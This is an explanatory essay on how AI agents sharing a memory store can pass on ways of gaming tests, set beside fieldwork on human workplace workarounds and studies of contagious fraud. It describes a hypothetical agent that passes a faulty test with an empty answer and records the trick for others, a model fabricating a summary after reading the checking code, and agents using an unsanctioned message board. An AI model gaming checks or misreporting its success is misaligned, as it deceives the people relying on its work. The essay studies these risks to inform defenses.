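# How AI agents with shared memory pass on ways around rules

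## Shared memory, specification gaming and how a technique passes between agents

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It might read a file, run a program, look at the result and choose its next step. By default, the agent keeps no record of this after the task ends, and the next run starts from the same model and instructions. Developers therefore give many agents a memory, which is a store outside the model that lasts from one task to the next. When several agents read from and write to the same store, they have a shared memory, and each can use what the others have worked out. Shared memory can also spread ways to pass a check without doing the work. Researchers call such behaviour specification gaming, or reward hacking when the check supplies a training reward or score.

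In a hypothetical case, a company has a group of coding agents working on its mailing software. One agent has to write a function that extracts postcodes from scanned letters. After several failed attempts, it finds that a faulty test accepts an empty answer. It submits one, passes, and saves a note to the shared memory that returning nothing works for postcode extraction. A second agent later gets a similar task, finds the note and does the same. The memory now holds two recorded successes for the method, but the company still has no working function. No one attacked the system or told either agent to cheat or share the method.

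### What an agent's memory consists of

*Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses a common division of agent memory into three kinds. Semantic memory holds facts about users and subjects, episodic memory holds records of earlier attempts, and procedural memory holds ways of doing things. In practice, these memories are mostly text: short notes, logs of past tasks, files in a shared folder, and reusable procedures that developers call skills.

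In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) reviewed 124 papers and found at least six structurally different things called "skills", including program functions, plain-language lessons and small add-ons to a model's weights. One widely used form is a folder with a text file that gives the skill's name, a description of when to use it, and instructions. An agent at first sees only the name and description, and opens the instructions if the skill seems to fit the task.

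Shared stores of this kind are already in commercial use. GitHub (2026) described a memory for its coding assistant Copilot in which each agent adds to and draws on one knowledge base, so that something learned while writing code can help with code review. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents ShareMem, a system in which each user has a separate agent. The agents pool their experience of how to do tasks but keep each user's preferences separate.

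A fleet is a group of agents run by one operator, often copies of the same model. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists four ways a fleet's memory can fail: entries leak to agents without permission to read them, outdated entries spread, contradictions go unresolved, or the origin of an entry is lost. The postcode note would not count as any of these failures, because its readers have permission, it is up to date, it contradicts nothing, and its origin is on record.

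A code repository or a log file can also serve as a shared store, even though neither is a memory product. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board in 2026.

### How an entry gets in and comes out

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that surveys describe agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service that Chalef and colleagues built and describe, is a current example.

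The software around the agent first records the events of each attempt in order, the reported outcome, and the strength of the evidence for that outcome. An agent's own claim that it succeeded counts as weak evidence, while a test suite counts as strong evidence once the operator has registered it as a verifier.

A language model then summarises the attempt, and another model role, the Reflector, proposes a new skill or a change to an old one, citing events in the record for each claim. One successful attempt is enough to support a new skill, but only if the success was strongly verified. Failed attempts can contribute descriptions of what goes wrong, but no steps to follow. A Curator, also a language model, checks every claim against the cited events, while scanners look for private data and for instructions that entered through a tool's output. A skill that passes these checks becomes available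 automatically unless the operator has asked for human approval.

When a later agent searches the store, the service ranks the matching skills by how well the text fits, multiplied by a search weight:

w = (k · n/(n+1) + s) / (k + t)

In the formula, n is the number of separate attempts that support the skill (a task and its retries count once), t is the number of later uses with a strongly verified outcome, and s is how many of those uses succeeded. The constant k sets how much the starting estimate counts. A skill with one supporting attempt starts at 0.5. If k is 4, an illustrative value, six successes in six uses raise the weight to 0.8, and six failures lower it to 0.2. The agent picks a skill from the list, reads the full procedure and does its task. The outcome then goes back into the formula.

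Agents do benefit from shared skills, at least on repeated tasks. Chalef and colleagues compiled skills from a strong model's runs and gave them to three weaker models. On three benchmarks, the weaker models' pass rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. Most of the gain came on tasks that the strong model had solved.

### What counts as gaming, and what a note can contain

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that the model's developers or users did not intend and that an evaluation function scores highly. A similar, older definition, which *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) attributes to Krakovna and colleagues, is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. Some writers use "reward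 hacking" only for exploits during training, while others apply it to any exploit of an evaluator, meaning the program, model or person that decides whether work passes.

One of the eight test settings in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' study resembles the postcode case. A model has to complete a set of tasks and save the answers in a file, but one task description is blank. The model can tell from the prompt that the checking code checks only that every task has an answer in roughly the right format. It games the test if it submits a passing answer without mentioning the missing description. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the article it had to summarise was missing, read the checking code, and made up a summary.

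An agent that finds a flaw like this could leave different kinds of notes. A note recommending a library that is already in the company's code and handles the postcode format correctly describes a legitimate shortcut, since it saves effort and the function works. A note reporting that the test accepts empty output and asking for a repair is a warning. Only a note recommending an empty answer because it passes the test contains a circumvention technique, which is a reusable way around a rule, restriction or check.

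The shortcut, the technique and the warning are easy for a reader to tell apart but hard for a memory system. The shortcut and the technique both appear as quick passes. The warning contains the same fact as the technique, so an agent under pressure to pass could use it as a recipe. Labelling attempts by outcome doesn't solve the problem either. In HyperSkill, a memory system described in *HYPERSKILL* (Xu, Yang and Huang, 2026), a language model turns successful attempts into strategies to follow and failed attempts into errors to avoid. If the evaluator wrongly counts a cheat as a success, the system stores it as a strategy. Such a system doesn't record what the developers and users intended, which is the first half of the two-part definition.

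### Five steps from one agent to the next

A technique spreads through shared memory only if an agent discovers it, it is recorded, the store retains it, and another agent retrieves and adopts it.

A fleet has the least protection at the discovery step. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every frontier model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of their settings. In a fleet, only one agent needs to find a flaw. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding it, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

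When an agent writes to shared memory, some systems save the whole attempt and others save a distilled lesson. Distilling can make a trick easier to reuse on other tasks. Zep's compiler replaces names and identifiers with placeholders so that a skill applies beyond one case and doesn't leak private data. Applied to Monday's attempt, the same rule would turn a remark about one faulty test into general advice on postcode tasks.

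The retrieval method determines which agents see the entry. SkillOS, a research system (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), matches the words of the new task against skills stored as text files. HyperSkill looks up similar past attempts and ranks a skill higher if it appears in more of them, so a technique that several agents have already used is more likely to be retrieved.

An agent can read a note without adopting the technique in it. It may ignore the note or report the flaw, so Zep logs the use of a skill separately from its retrieval. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that agents tend to reproduce a retrieved record closely when the new task resembles the old one, which gives some reason to expect copying.

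As long as an entry stays in the store, any later search can retrieve it, and each successful use may add another record supporting it.

### Why a store that keeps what passed also keeps cheats

Most memory systems need a rule for what to keep, and the obvious one is to keep what worked. But "worked" means "passed the evaluator". Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that passing a flawed evaluator doesn't show whether a program solved the task or exploited the check.

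Storing only the attempts that pass can even increase the share of cheats. Suppose that out of 100 attempts at a hard task, 10 succeed honestly, 5 pass by gaming and 85 fail. Cheats make up 5% of the attempts but a third of the 15 stored passes. On harder tasks, fewer attempts pass honestly, so cheats make up a larger share of what is stored.

Scoring entries after they are admitted to memory makes the problem worse. HyperSkill gives each entry a utility score that is 70% success rate and 30% economy of steps, and it deletes entries that score below 0.2 after at least three retrievals. A cheat that passes every time in the minimum number of steps would score 1, while an honest method that succeeds half the time at middling length would score 0.5. Xu and colleagues tested the system on a single agent's store and did not study gaming, so this comparison follows from the formula, not from their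 results. When the agent judged its own success without seeing the correct answers, it kept between 87.7% and 96.8% of its performance, which is reassuring about ordinary misjudgments. But a faulty test returns the same wrong verdict every time, so further trials only add successes to the cheat's record.

An experiment by Xiong and colleagues shows how much the evaluator matters, although it concerned plain errors and not cheating. They ran a simulated driving agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, through 2,000 cases under different rules for what to save. With a fixed memory of correct examples, the agent succeeded 40.5% of the time. Saving every attempt lowered this to 32.5%. Letting a language model decide what to save gave 37.0%, still worse than saving nothing new, while a strict check against the true answers gave 50.9%. The language-model judge did help a second agent, which answered questions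 about health records, so using a coarse filter is not always worse than saving nothing new.

Current systems differ in how well they guard against a wrong verdict. In its tests, SkillOS took its success signal from the model that had done the task. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026), on agents that write scripts for chip-design software, warns that agents can game tests they generate themselves, and concludes that a growing memory needs an external gate based on ground truth. Zep comes closer to this because it does not build skills on an agent's own report of success. But Chalef and colleagues say that the service authenticates where a verdict came from and does not prove that it is true. Monday's empty answer passed a real test suite. If the company had registered that suite, the pass would count as strong evidence, and the Curator would rate the claim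 as well supported, because the events do show an empty answer passing. An operator can require a further evaluation before a skill goes live, which would help if that evaluation did not share the original test's fault.

Checking whether a note is accurate does not help much either, because a note about a loophole can be true. Copilot stores facts with citations to the code behind them and, according to GitHub's documentation, checks those citations against the current version before using the facts. When GitHub planted false memories as a test, its agents found the contradictions and corrected the entries. But an accurate note that a particular test accepts empty output would pass this check until someone repaired the test. Copilot's memories also expire after 28 days (GitHub, 2026), which limits retention unless another agent rediscovers the flaw or writes the note again.

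Deleting an entry from memory may not undo its effects. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let an agent accumulate skills over five rounds of command-line tasks. Its performance peaked in the third round, then lost most of its gain. When they removed the skills they had identified as the cause, the agent recovered only 17% of the loss. They attribute this to the system writing new skills with the old ones in view, which passes flaws into later entries that never mention the source. These skills were defective, not deliberate cheats, but a technique for getting around rules could spread the same way.

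### Spread without an attacker

Much of the research on contaminated memory concerns text or code that an attacker or experimenter plants in the memory store to change what agents do. Chalef and colleagues review several such attacks. In one, an attacker with no access to the store sends the agent queries that lead it to write the harmful records itself. They also cite a survey of 98,380 public skills that found 157 malicious ones.

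The postcode case is an example of emergent spread, in which agents find a technique themselves and share it without being told to. Hu and colleagues likewise distinguish attacks that begin with an outsider's material from strategies that pass between agents during normal collaboration. A scanner can look for instructions that came from outside or for authors without write permission, but neither check would flag an emergent technique, which has a legitimate author and an accurate record of success. The two kinds of spread can also mix, since agents may keep copying a planted technique long after the attacker has left, for the same reason they would copy one of their own.

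### Memory in a store and habits in the weights

Two agents can cheat in the same way without having learned it from each other. Copies of one model share its weights, the numbers set by training, so they also share its habits. Training can strengthen a habit of gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. Tuesday's agent might have found the empty answer even if it had never opened the memory. Showing amplification, meaning more specification gaming because of shared memory, requires comparing a fleet that has the memory with the same fleet without it.

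Information in a memory store is easier to inspect and remove than information in a model's weights, but it is also easier to transfer between models. Chalef and colleagues passed skills from an Anthropic model to models from OpenAI and DeepSeek without retraining any of them. A technique for getting around rules could be passed on in the same way if it were stored in the same format.

Li describes distillation as a stage in some skill libraries when developers train a model on the library's accumulated contents. If the library contains a technique at that point, the model can learn it as a habit, and deleting the original note will no longer remove it.

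## Fieldwork on how workers learn and pass on workarounds

Workers taught each other ways around rules long before software agents could, and sociologists have watched them do it. These informal departures from official procedure are usually called workarounds, and they may be harmful, harmless or useful. Researchers have taken factory jobs, travelled with repair technicians and followed nurses on their rounds, often for months. A company's records can show that work passed inspection, but seldom who taught the worker to get it through.

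### A ceiling on output and how a newcomer learned it

From late 1944 to the summer of 1945, Donald Roy ran a drill in a metalworking plant near Chicago. He was a doctoral student in sociology who needed the money, and he told neither the managers nor his workmates that he was studying them. For ten months he kept a diary, which he wrote mostly from memory at the end of the day, and noted how many pieces he made. Roy's *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique* (2000) is the French translation of his first paper on the shop, published in 1952.

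The plant paid operators a price for each good piece, with a guaranteed minimum of 85 cents an hour, so in theory they could earn more by making more. Roy's own hourly output over 1,351 hours of piecework fell into two clusters. In about half of those hours he made less than 85 cents' worth, most often between 35 and 54 cents' worth. In the other half he reached or beat the minimum, and nearly three quarters of those hours fell between $1.25 and $1.34. Only an hour and a half was above $1.34. Both clusters appeared in his first four months and again in the next six, so they were not simply the result of his becoming more skilled. Roy concluded that operators sorted jobs into good ones, on which they worked up to an agreed ceiling and stopped, and bad ones, on which they took the minimum and barely tried.

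He learned about the ceiling from a skilled operator, Jack Starkey, not from management. A personnel clerk had told him that drill operators averaged $1.25 an hour. While he waited for a machine, he watched Starkey, who lost his temper at the word "average". Starkey said $1.25 was the most a man could turn in, however much he was able to make. If anyone turned in more, the Methods Department would retime the job and cut its price, and everyone would then work harder for the same money.

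The day after Roy first reached the ceiling, Joe Mucha, who ran Roy's machine on the day shift, warned him not to go above it and gave him a daily limit of $10.25. When Roy later turned in $10.50, Starkey waited for Mucha to leave and explained in a friendly way that this was too much. He said Roy could turn in $1.28 or $1.29 an hour, but not $1.30. He also told Roy about two operators on one machine who had competed until they reached $1.65. The company then halved the price, and the two men were stuck with the job because no one else would take it.

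Roy had no way to check that story. Operators talked constantly about price cuts, but he pointed out that such talk did not prove that fear of cuts caused the ceiling. Proving that would require removing the fear and seeing whether output rose. He did find some outside support for the fear in a memoir by John Mills, a former telephone engineer. Western Electric had a reputation for never cutting a piece price, but Mills recalled that when a job there paid too well, engineers redesigned it and the company set new terms for what was now a new job.

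The operators also controlled how much output was recorded each day by holding back finished pieces and turning them in on another day. On 22 March, Roy made 89 pieces, added 40 he had held back, and reported 129. His idle time grew as he became more skilled. On jobs where he reached the ceiling, he was idle for an average of 1.39 hours in every eight between March and August, and for about two hours by August. He tried working as fast as he could on some of the jobs, usually for a short time, and estimated that 20 of them would have paid an average of about $2.01 an hour without the ceiling.

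Workers used a second technique when the company was about to set a price. Roy was drilling a new gear part that the timekeepers had not yet priced. Al McCann, who was then setting up the machines, started him at slow speeds and told him that a fast day would lead to a poor price. An operator at the next machine thought even those speeds were too fast. Roy turned in 64 pieces. The next day the job had a price, and he made 150 in seven and a half hours. The operators were gaming the standard while the company was still setting it, so the company's later records would have shown workers beating a target that they had helped to lower.

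A shared practice could also outlast the reason for it. For at least nine months, the operators on Starkey's machine made only two or three of a hinge part an hour because they thought the 23-cent price was too low. The slowdown partly worked, as the company raised the price to 28 cents and then to 31. McCann, who had joined in, believed that a piece took exactly 16 minutes, which would have made even 31 cents a poor price. When he got sick of dawdling, he turned up the machine's speed and soon found that he could finish a good day's output in six hours. He told Roy he was sorry he hadn't started earlier. The group had relied on an estimate that no one had tested at the higher speed, and testing it openly would have broken their agreement.

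### Getting round a rule together

Operators could hold back output by agreeing among themselves, but they needed help from people in other jobs to get round the shop's other rules. A second paper by Roy, *Efficiency and the Fix* (1954), describes this help. It is included in *Un sociologue à l'usine*, a French collection of Roy's work, and Karlsson retells the case in *The Tool Crib* (2012). The operators were convinced they could not earn a decent piece-rate wage if they followed management's instructions. They worked out a "fix" with the set-up men, the inspectors, the attendants in the tool crib (the store that issued tools), the stockmen and the clerks who recorded working time. They hid most of this from management, which believed it had more control than it did.

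Management kept adding rules. In April 1945, Roy finished early and wanted to get ahead on the next job, but operators now had to show the stockman a work order before getting any material, so he sat idle for the rest of the evening. According to the 1954 paper, such rules slowed operators down at first, but tool-crib attendants and other helpers gradually went back to doing what the rules were meant to stop. A new rule changed what people had to conceal, but operators still needed quick service.

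These alliances shifted. Jean-Michel Chapoulie's introduction to Roy's collection draws on another paper, which Roy never published. Relations between operators and inspectors moved between open hostility and near harmony, depending on whether their interests clashed at the time. Even operators and set-up men, who were usually allies, could fall out. The groups that took part in the fix cooperated to raise production, although the same operators held production down on the best-paid jobs. They broke rules in both cases, trying to earn a reasonable wage for a tolerable effort.

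*Crime and Punishment in the Factory* (Bensman and Gerver, 1963) describes a more dangerous workaround at an aircraft plant, the use of a tap, a small tool that cuts a new screw thread. Workers assembling wings had to drive bolts into nuts that did not always line up with the holes. When they didn't line up, workers were supposed to take down parts of the assembly and realign them, which could take hours. Using a tap got the bolt in, but it weakened the fastening and hid the poor fit. The company treated this as the worst offence against workmanship and could dismiss a worker just for having a tap. Bensman and Gerver report that at least half of the workers who might need a tap owned one.

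New workers learned about the tap on the job rather than in training, when a bolt would not go in and an experienced mechanic came over to help, perhaps telling them to watch for the inspector. Later they borrowed a tap, and in time they got their own. They also learned the other mechanics' informal limits on its use. A good mechanic tried the approved methods first and tapped sparingly, while someone who used the tap every time got a bad reputation.

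The foremen knew about the tapping, but they had schedules to meet. They occasionally lectured the crew against it or told off someone whom an inspector had caught, but they mostly wanted the workers to be discreet. When inspectors from the Air Force, the plant's customer, came round, the workers hid their taps. This policing kept the practice out of sight and perhaps limited it, but did not end it. For Bensman and Gerver, the case showed that people who break a rule are not necessarily rejecting the organisation's aims. A plant has several aims at once, and using the tap served one of them at the expense of another.

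### Repair tips, from stories to a shared store

Unlike the operators and the assemblers, who could lean over and show each other what to do, Xerox's repair technicians spent their days at customers' offices, usually alone. In the 1980s the company wanted them to be more productive and had an anthropologist from its Palo Alto research centre observe them. Government Technology's *The Art of Knowledge Sharing* recounts that executives were startled to learn the technicians were spending time together around coffee pots and in the parts warehouse.

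*Talking about Machines* (1996) describes how Xerox technicians used stories to diagnose faults in photocopiers. Julian Orr, who wrote it, was an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and had trained as a technician himself. Xerox supplied manuals that listed the tests to run for each error code in order to find the right repair, but they could not cover every fault, and some codes pointed to the wrong part. In one case that Orr followed, a technician and a more senior specialist could not make sense of a machine's failures. They exchanged stories about other machines and tried what the stories suggested until the symptoms matched a fault that one of them recognised. The story of that repair could then help other technicians. Telling a good story also improved the teller's reputation, which gave technicians a reason to pass on what they knew.

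Stories were a limited way to reach a large workforce. KMWorld's *Revisting the Knowledge Company of the Year* put the number of Xerox technicians at 14,000 and reported that they kept the names and telephone numbers of colleagues who had solved a particular problem. A technician who didn't know the right person had no one to call. In KMWorld's *Xerox from internal solution to KM product*, Dan Holtshouse of Xerox described how solutions were lost when someone solved a new problem on the spot and moved on to the next one without the solution getting into a guide.

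Eureka, the database of tips that Xerox built in response, started as an artificial intelligence project, as Whalen and Bobrow (2011) recall in *Communal knowledge sharing*. The researchers had designed an expert system, a program that would run on the technician's laptop and diagnose faults. When they observed the technicians, they realised that known problems were already in the book. The technicians needed help with the other problems, for which they often invented their own solutions.

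Bobrow and Whalen described the resulting system in an earlier article, *Community Knowledge Sharing in Practice* (2002). A technician who found a fix wrote a short tip giving the symptom, cause and remedy. An experienced specialist in that type of machine then reviewed it. The specialist could question the author, correct the tip, and release it to everyone or reject it. The author's name stayed on the tip. The designers considered paying for contributions, but technicians preferred recognition from their peers, and paying for each tip would have rewarded quantity, giving people a reason to game the database.

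The store grew to tens of thousands of tips, and the management press widely repeated an estimate that it had saved $100 million. The details of individual successes are less certain. KMWorld's *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge* reports that technicians in São Paulo were about to replace a $40,000 colour copier when they found a tip from Canada, changed a 90-cent connector and got the machine working. Xerox passed the tip to manufacturing so that the fault could be fixed at the source. destinationCRM's *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips Globally* describes what seems to be the same repair, but in that version the technicians had worked on the machine for three days and the solution was to clean a fuse contact. A success story can stay famous while its technical details change, which is a reason to treat the reported savings as Xerox's case for its system and not as a measurement.

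Eureka is the closest human precedent for the shared memories that agents now use, and it had two protections that would have been hard to get past with a loophole. The reviewer understood the machine and could ask a tip's author what had happened. Customers also cared whether the repair worked and would ring again if the copier still jammed, so a tip for closing service calls without repairing anything would not have worked for long. Nothing similar corrected the use of the tap, because the inspector was satisfied once the bolt was in, and any harm would come later, to somebody who had never seen the assembly line.

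### When the procedure gets in the way of the job

Hospitals adopted barcode systems to prevent medication errors. Before giving a dose, a nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug, and the computer checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are correct. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), by Ross Koppel and colleagues, examines how this worked in practice across five hospitals. The researchers observed nurses, interviewed staff and managers, attended meetings and analysed the systems' logs of overridden warnings.

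Researchers identified 15 types of workaround to hospital barcode scanning. In some, nurses skipped the scan, while in others they scanned a barcode in a way that didn't verify what it was meant to. For example, staff kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on carts, door frames or belt rings, and a nurse who scanned one of those got the computer's approval without confirming who was in the bed. The system used a matching code as a proxy for a matching patient, and staff had found a way to supply the code without checking the patient. This closely resembles how AI agents game a specification.

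Koppel and colleagues also listed 31 types of cause, few of which suggest laziness. Medicine labels were crumpled, smudged or missing, and some drugs arrived with no barcode. Patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands. Scanner batteries ran out, and the wireless connection dropped. In an emergency, nurses had no time to fix these problems. They had to follow the procedure and give the medicine on time, and sometimes they could not do both.

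The logs gave a count of actual events, which is rare in this literature. Nurses overrode the system's warnings for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the medicines that they charted. These figures show that bypassing the check was a routine part of the work at the hospitals whose logs the team examined. They do not measure how often patients were harmed, because an override may be correct, for example when the system's information is out of date.

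### How an exception becomes normal

A hospital workaround can begin and end within a shift, but the drift that the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) took years. She used documents, testimony and interviews to reconstruct how engineers and managers had judged the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets before Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

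The designers had expected the rubber rings that sealed the joints to stay undamaged in flight. On the second shuttle mission, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of them. The engineers investigated, decided the joint still had a safe margin, recorded the risk as acceptable and kept flying. When later flights brought more damage, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted. Each safe return seemed to confirm the last decision, and the range of acceptable damage widened. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

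Vaughan found that the managers had largely followed NASA's procedures, although she had expected to find them breaking rules under pressure to keep to a schedule. They reviewed each problem, and the reviews made each new exception official. But what they accepted departed from what the designers had first expected of the joint. In any memory store with a review step, reviewers who compare a new entry with the entries they approved before, and not with the original purpose, can approve every step of a long drift away from that purpose.

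### What the settings had in common

In all these places, people faced demands that they could not easily meet at the same time. Roy's workmates wanted to earn more without showing the company that it could pay less per piece. The aircraft assemblers' schedule left little time for the approved repair, and the nurses' scanners failed while patients waited. The Xerox technicians faced a milder form of the problem when the manual did not explain how to fix a broken machine. In such cases, telling people to follow the procedure does little to solve their problem.

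Workers usually learned a workaround from someone they already relied on, who often had a stake in the lesson too. Mucha ran the same jobs as Roy on the same machine, so a price cut that Roy provoked would have reduced Mucha's pay as well. Mucha therefore had good reason to explain the ceiling and to check every day that Roy kept to it. With the tap, a clumsy beginner could bring an inspection on the whole crew, which may be why mechanics taught restraint along with the technique. A note in a database has no such teacher, though a reviewer and a named author partly replace one.

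Supervisors mostly permitted workarounds by not intervening. On the April evening when Roy sat idle, none of the bosses seemed to mind. Ed Sokolsky, who worked nights on Starkey's machine, told Roy he regularly finished his ten hours' work by eleven and had nothing to do until three. Sometimes Sokolsky left early and had someone else clock him out. On the day shift, when senior managers were around, operators had to stretch the same work over the full eight hours. The newcomer could learn which rules the foremen enforced, and when, better from watching them than from any announcement.

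Finally, people could easily see the benefit of a workaround but not the harm it might do. A crew could see the bolt go in but would not see the wing ten years later. NASA's engineers had likewise seen a series of successful flights. An agent memory that ranks entries by how often they passed also records the benefit of a workaround and leaves out the later harm.

### The case for workarounds

Many workarounds are defensible, and some should become the official procedure. No set of instructions covers everything, and most workplaces depend on people who fill the gaps sensibly. Trade unions have used this in work-to-rule actions, in which employees slow the workplace down badly by following every instruction to the letter. Roy similarly argued that managers at his plant made the workforce less efficient by issuing many new rules and orders meant to speed up production.

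A workaround can also show where a rule is bad. Koppel and colleagues collected 31 causes of workarounds, which together list what needed fixing in the barcode systems. They argued for improving the design of the systems and how they fit into nurses' work. Punishing nurses for the spare barcodes would not have fixed the chewed wristbands.

A more basic objection concerns who decides what counts as a departure. In the 1920s and 1930s, researchers under Elton Mayo found workers at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant holding output to an informal quota. Mayo attributed this to a failure to understand management's economic reasoning. Roy thought his own workmates understood economics well enough and were making their own calculations. Tom Lupton, who carried out two shop-floor studies in 1955 and 1956, also worried that earlier research had taken management's goals for granted, a concern discussed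 by the Talking About Organizations Podcast (2022). In Roy's shop, workers could see the ceiling on output as reasonable protection against a company that cut piecework prices, while management could see it as wasting between a sixth and a third of the working time on the best jobs.

These are good arguments against treating every workaround as misconduct, but weaker ones for leaving workarounds alone. The tap also kept the work going, and the people it endangered had no say in it. Even when a workaround is harmless, secrecy is a problem, because a rule that everyone quietly avoids looks to managers like a rule that works. The fix in Roy's shop helped the operators but gave management no reason to withdraw the rules that had made it necessary. Eureka did better, because a technician who shared a tip after solving a customer's problem was also reporting a fault, under his own name, to people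 who could stop it from recurring. A useful test for a workaround is therefore whether those who use it would be willing to describe it to the people who wrote the rule.

### What an observer on the floor cannot tell

Fieldwork is good at showing that something happens and how, but poor at showing how often. Roy's shop had just over a hundred workers, and he based his estimates of lost time mainly on his own output. He argued that he was about average, since four of the men doing similar work on his shift were better than he was and seven were worse, though only three of those seven stayed long enough to belong to the group. That is a fair argument, but the estimates still depend mainly on one worker's record.

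The setting was also unusual. In Chapoulie's account, the plant had grown from about 750 employees in 1939 to 4,000 in 1944 to meet wartime orders. Labour was scarce, wages were largely frozen, dismissals were rare, and workers could not easily leave for another employer. Roy worked evenings, when fewer supervisors were present. Chapoulie therefore warns against applying the detailed findings to other workers in other periods. He does think that the variety of ways workers resist can be generalised, and notes that a historian found many of the same ones in French engineering works between the wars. Burawoy worked at the same plant some thirty years after Roy. Comparing their experiences in *Manufacturing Consent*, he found operators still absorbed in the game of "making out", their term for beating the piece rate, although the plant had a new owner and very different labour relations.

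Researchers can misread what they see even when they are present. Roy once saw the man at the next machine doing very little and assumed the man had reached the ceiling, when he was working slowly on a job that had no price yet. Roy also misjudged his own behaviour when he spent a shift dawdling to influence a rate, then learned the next day that the company had already set it. If a researcher can be wrong about which workaround he is using himself, counts based on watching other people need some caution. Studies that begin with a disaster, such as Vaughan's account of the decisions that led to Challenger, leave out the many organisations that must have accepted small departures for years without an accident, and nobody has written the history of those organisations.

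It is hardest to establish whether one worker's behaviour caused another's. Roy noticed that Mucha, the day operator on his drill, turned in about as much as he did. Mucha had certainly coached Roy, whose diary records the conversations. But the two men also had the same machine, jobs and prices, and two strangers with those incentives might have settled on much the same figure. To separate a colleague's influence from that of a shared situation, researchers need to follow many people as their colleagues change.

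## Statistical studies of misconduct among colleagues, and what carries over to agents

A draft of *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) opens with the case of Stratton Oakmont, an American investment firm that regulators expelled after it had become known for fraud. Many of its advisers found jobs at other firms, and shortly afterwards some of their new colleagues began to commit similar frauds. The newcomers may have corrupted these colleagues, but a firm that was willing to hire from Stratton Oakmont may already have had advisers with few scruples, or a pay scheme that rewarded fraud.

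### Why shared behaviour does not prove spread

Colleagues can behave alike for three reasons, which Dimmock et al. take from the economist Charles Manski. One may influence another, by teaching a technique or making it seem acceptable. Similar people may have chosen the same workplace, which economists call selection. Or colleagues may share a manager, a pay scheme or a type of customer, and respond to it in the same way.

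Selection is common among financial advisers. *Some 20% of Oppenheimer financial advisers cited for misconduct*, published by InvestmentNews, describes research showing that 44% of advisers who leave a job because of misconduct are hired by another firm within a year. Many of those who are fired end up at firms with more misconduct than the one they left. Such a firm would have dishonest advisers working together even if none of them had learned anything from the others.

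If a researcher compares two colleagues' records over the same three years, either colleague could have influenced the other. Manski called this the reflection problem. In a good design, therefore, someone's colleagues change for reasons unrelated to that person, and the researcher uses the new colleagues' records from before they met.

### Following people as their colleagues change

Mergers come close to meeting both conditions. The published version of *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) covers American advisory firms that merged between 1999 and 2011. It illustrates the method with two firms that both have branches in Atlanta and Boston. The first firm's Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct, and everyone else has a clean record. After the merger, the second firm's Atlanta advisers share an office with the offenders, while its Boston advisers get new colleagues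 with clean records. If the Atlanta group then commits more misconduct than the Boston group, the firm's pay scheme and its reasons for merging cannot explain the difference, because both groups came from the same firm.

The draft covers 483 mergers, and its main analysis has about 122,000 observations, one for each adviser in each merger. *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018), a summary for managers, defines misconduct as a customer complaint that ended in a settlement of at least $10,000 or a lost arbitration case.

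Dimmock and colleagues found that advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. Misconduct was rare, so the absolute change was small. The draft gives unadjusted figures for advisers with clean records from low-fraud branches. Over the next three years, 1.51% of those who joined another low-fraud group committed fraud, compared with 2.42% of those who joined a high-fraud group, a difference of about nine in every thousand.

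As a check, Dimmock and colleagues randomly reassigned advisers among the merged branches of each adviser's own firm and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. None of the random assignments produced an effect half as large as the real one. The effect also held when they compared branches of the same firm in the same county.

The main weakness is that the mergers were not random. Tookes and Yimfor (2025) found in *Misconduct Synergies* that firms tend to merge with others whose misconduct records resemble their own, and that employees with bad records often leave the acquired firm afterwards. Comparing branches within a firm addresses the similarity between merging firms. To address the departures, the draft includes a test that counts departed advisers as if they had stayed, which reduces the effect only slightly. The method still assumes that firms did not plan mergers around branch-level differences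 related to fraud.

Supervisors, rather than colleagues, might explain the effect. *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct* reports that individual supervisors account for at least as much of the variation in branch misconduct as firms do. Dimmock and colleagues' result changed little when they controlled for supervisors with a record of fraud, or when they left supervisors out of the sample. These tests do not entirely rule out supervisors as the cause, because a lax supervisor can have a clean record. Better evidence against this explanation is that the effect was about as large for advisers from the acquiring firm as for those from the acquired firm. If lax management were responsible, it should mostly have affected the advisers who came under the acquirer's management.

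Dimmock and Gerken estimate that each case of misconduct leads, on average, to another 0.59 cases through colleagues. If each case directly led to 0.37 more, the total would be 0.37 + 0.37² + 0.37³ + …, or about 0.59, so the estimate seems to include both direct and indirect influence among colleagues. Influence of this strength would increase the number of cases by more than half, but would not make it grow indefinitely.

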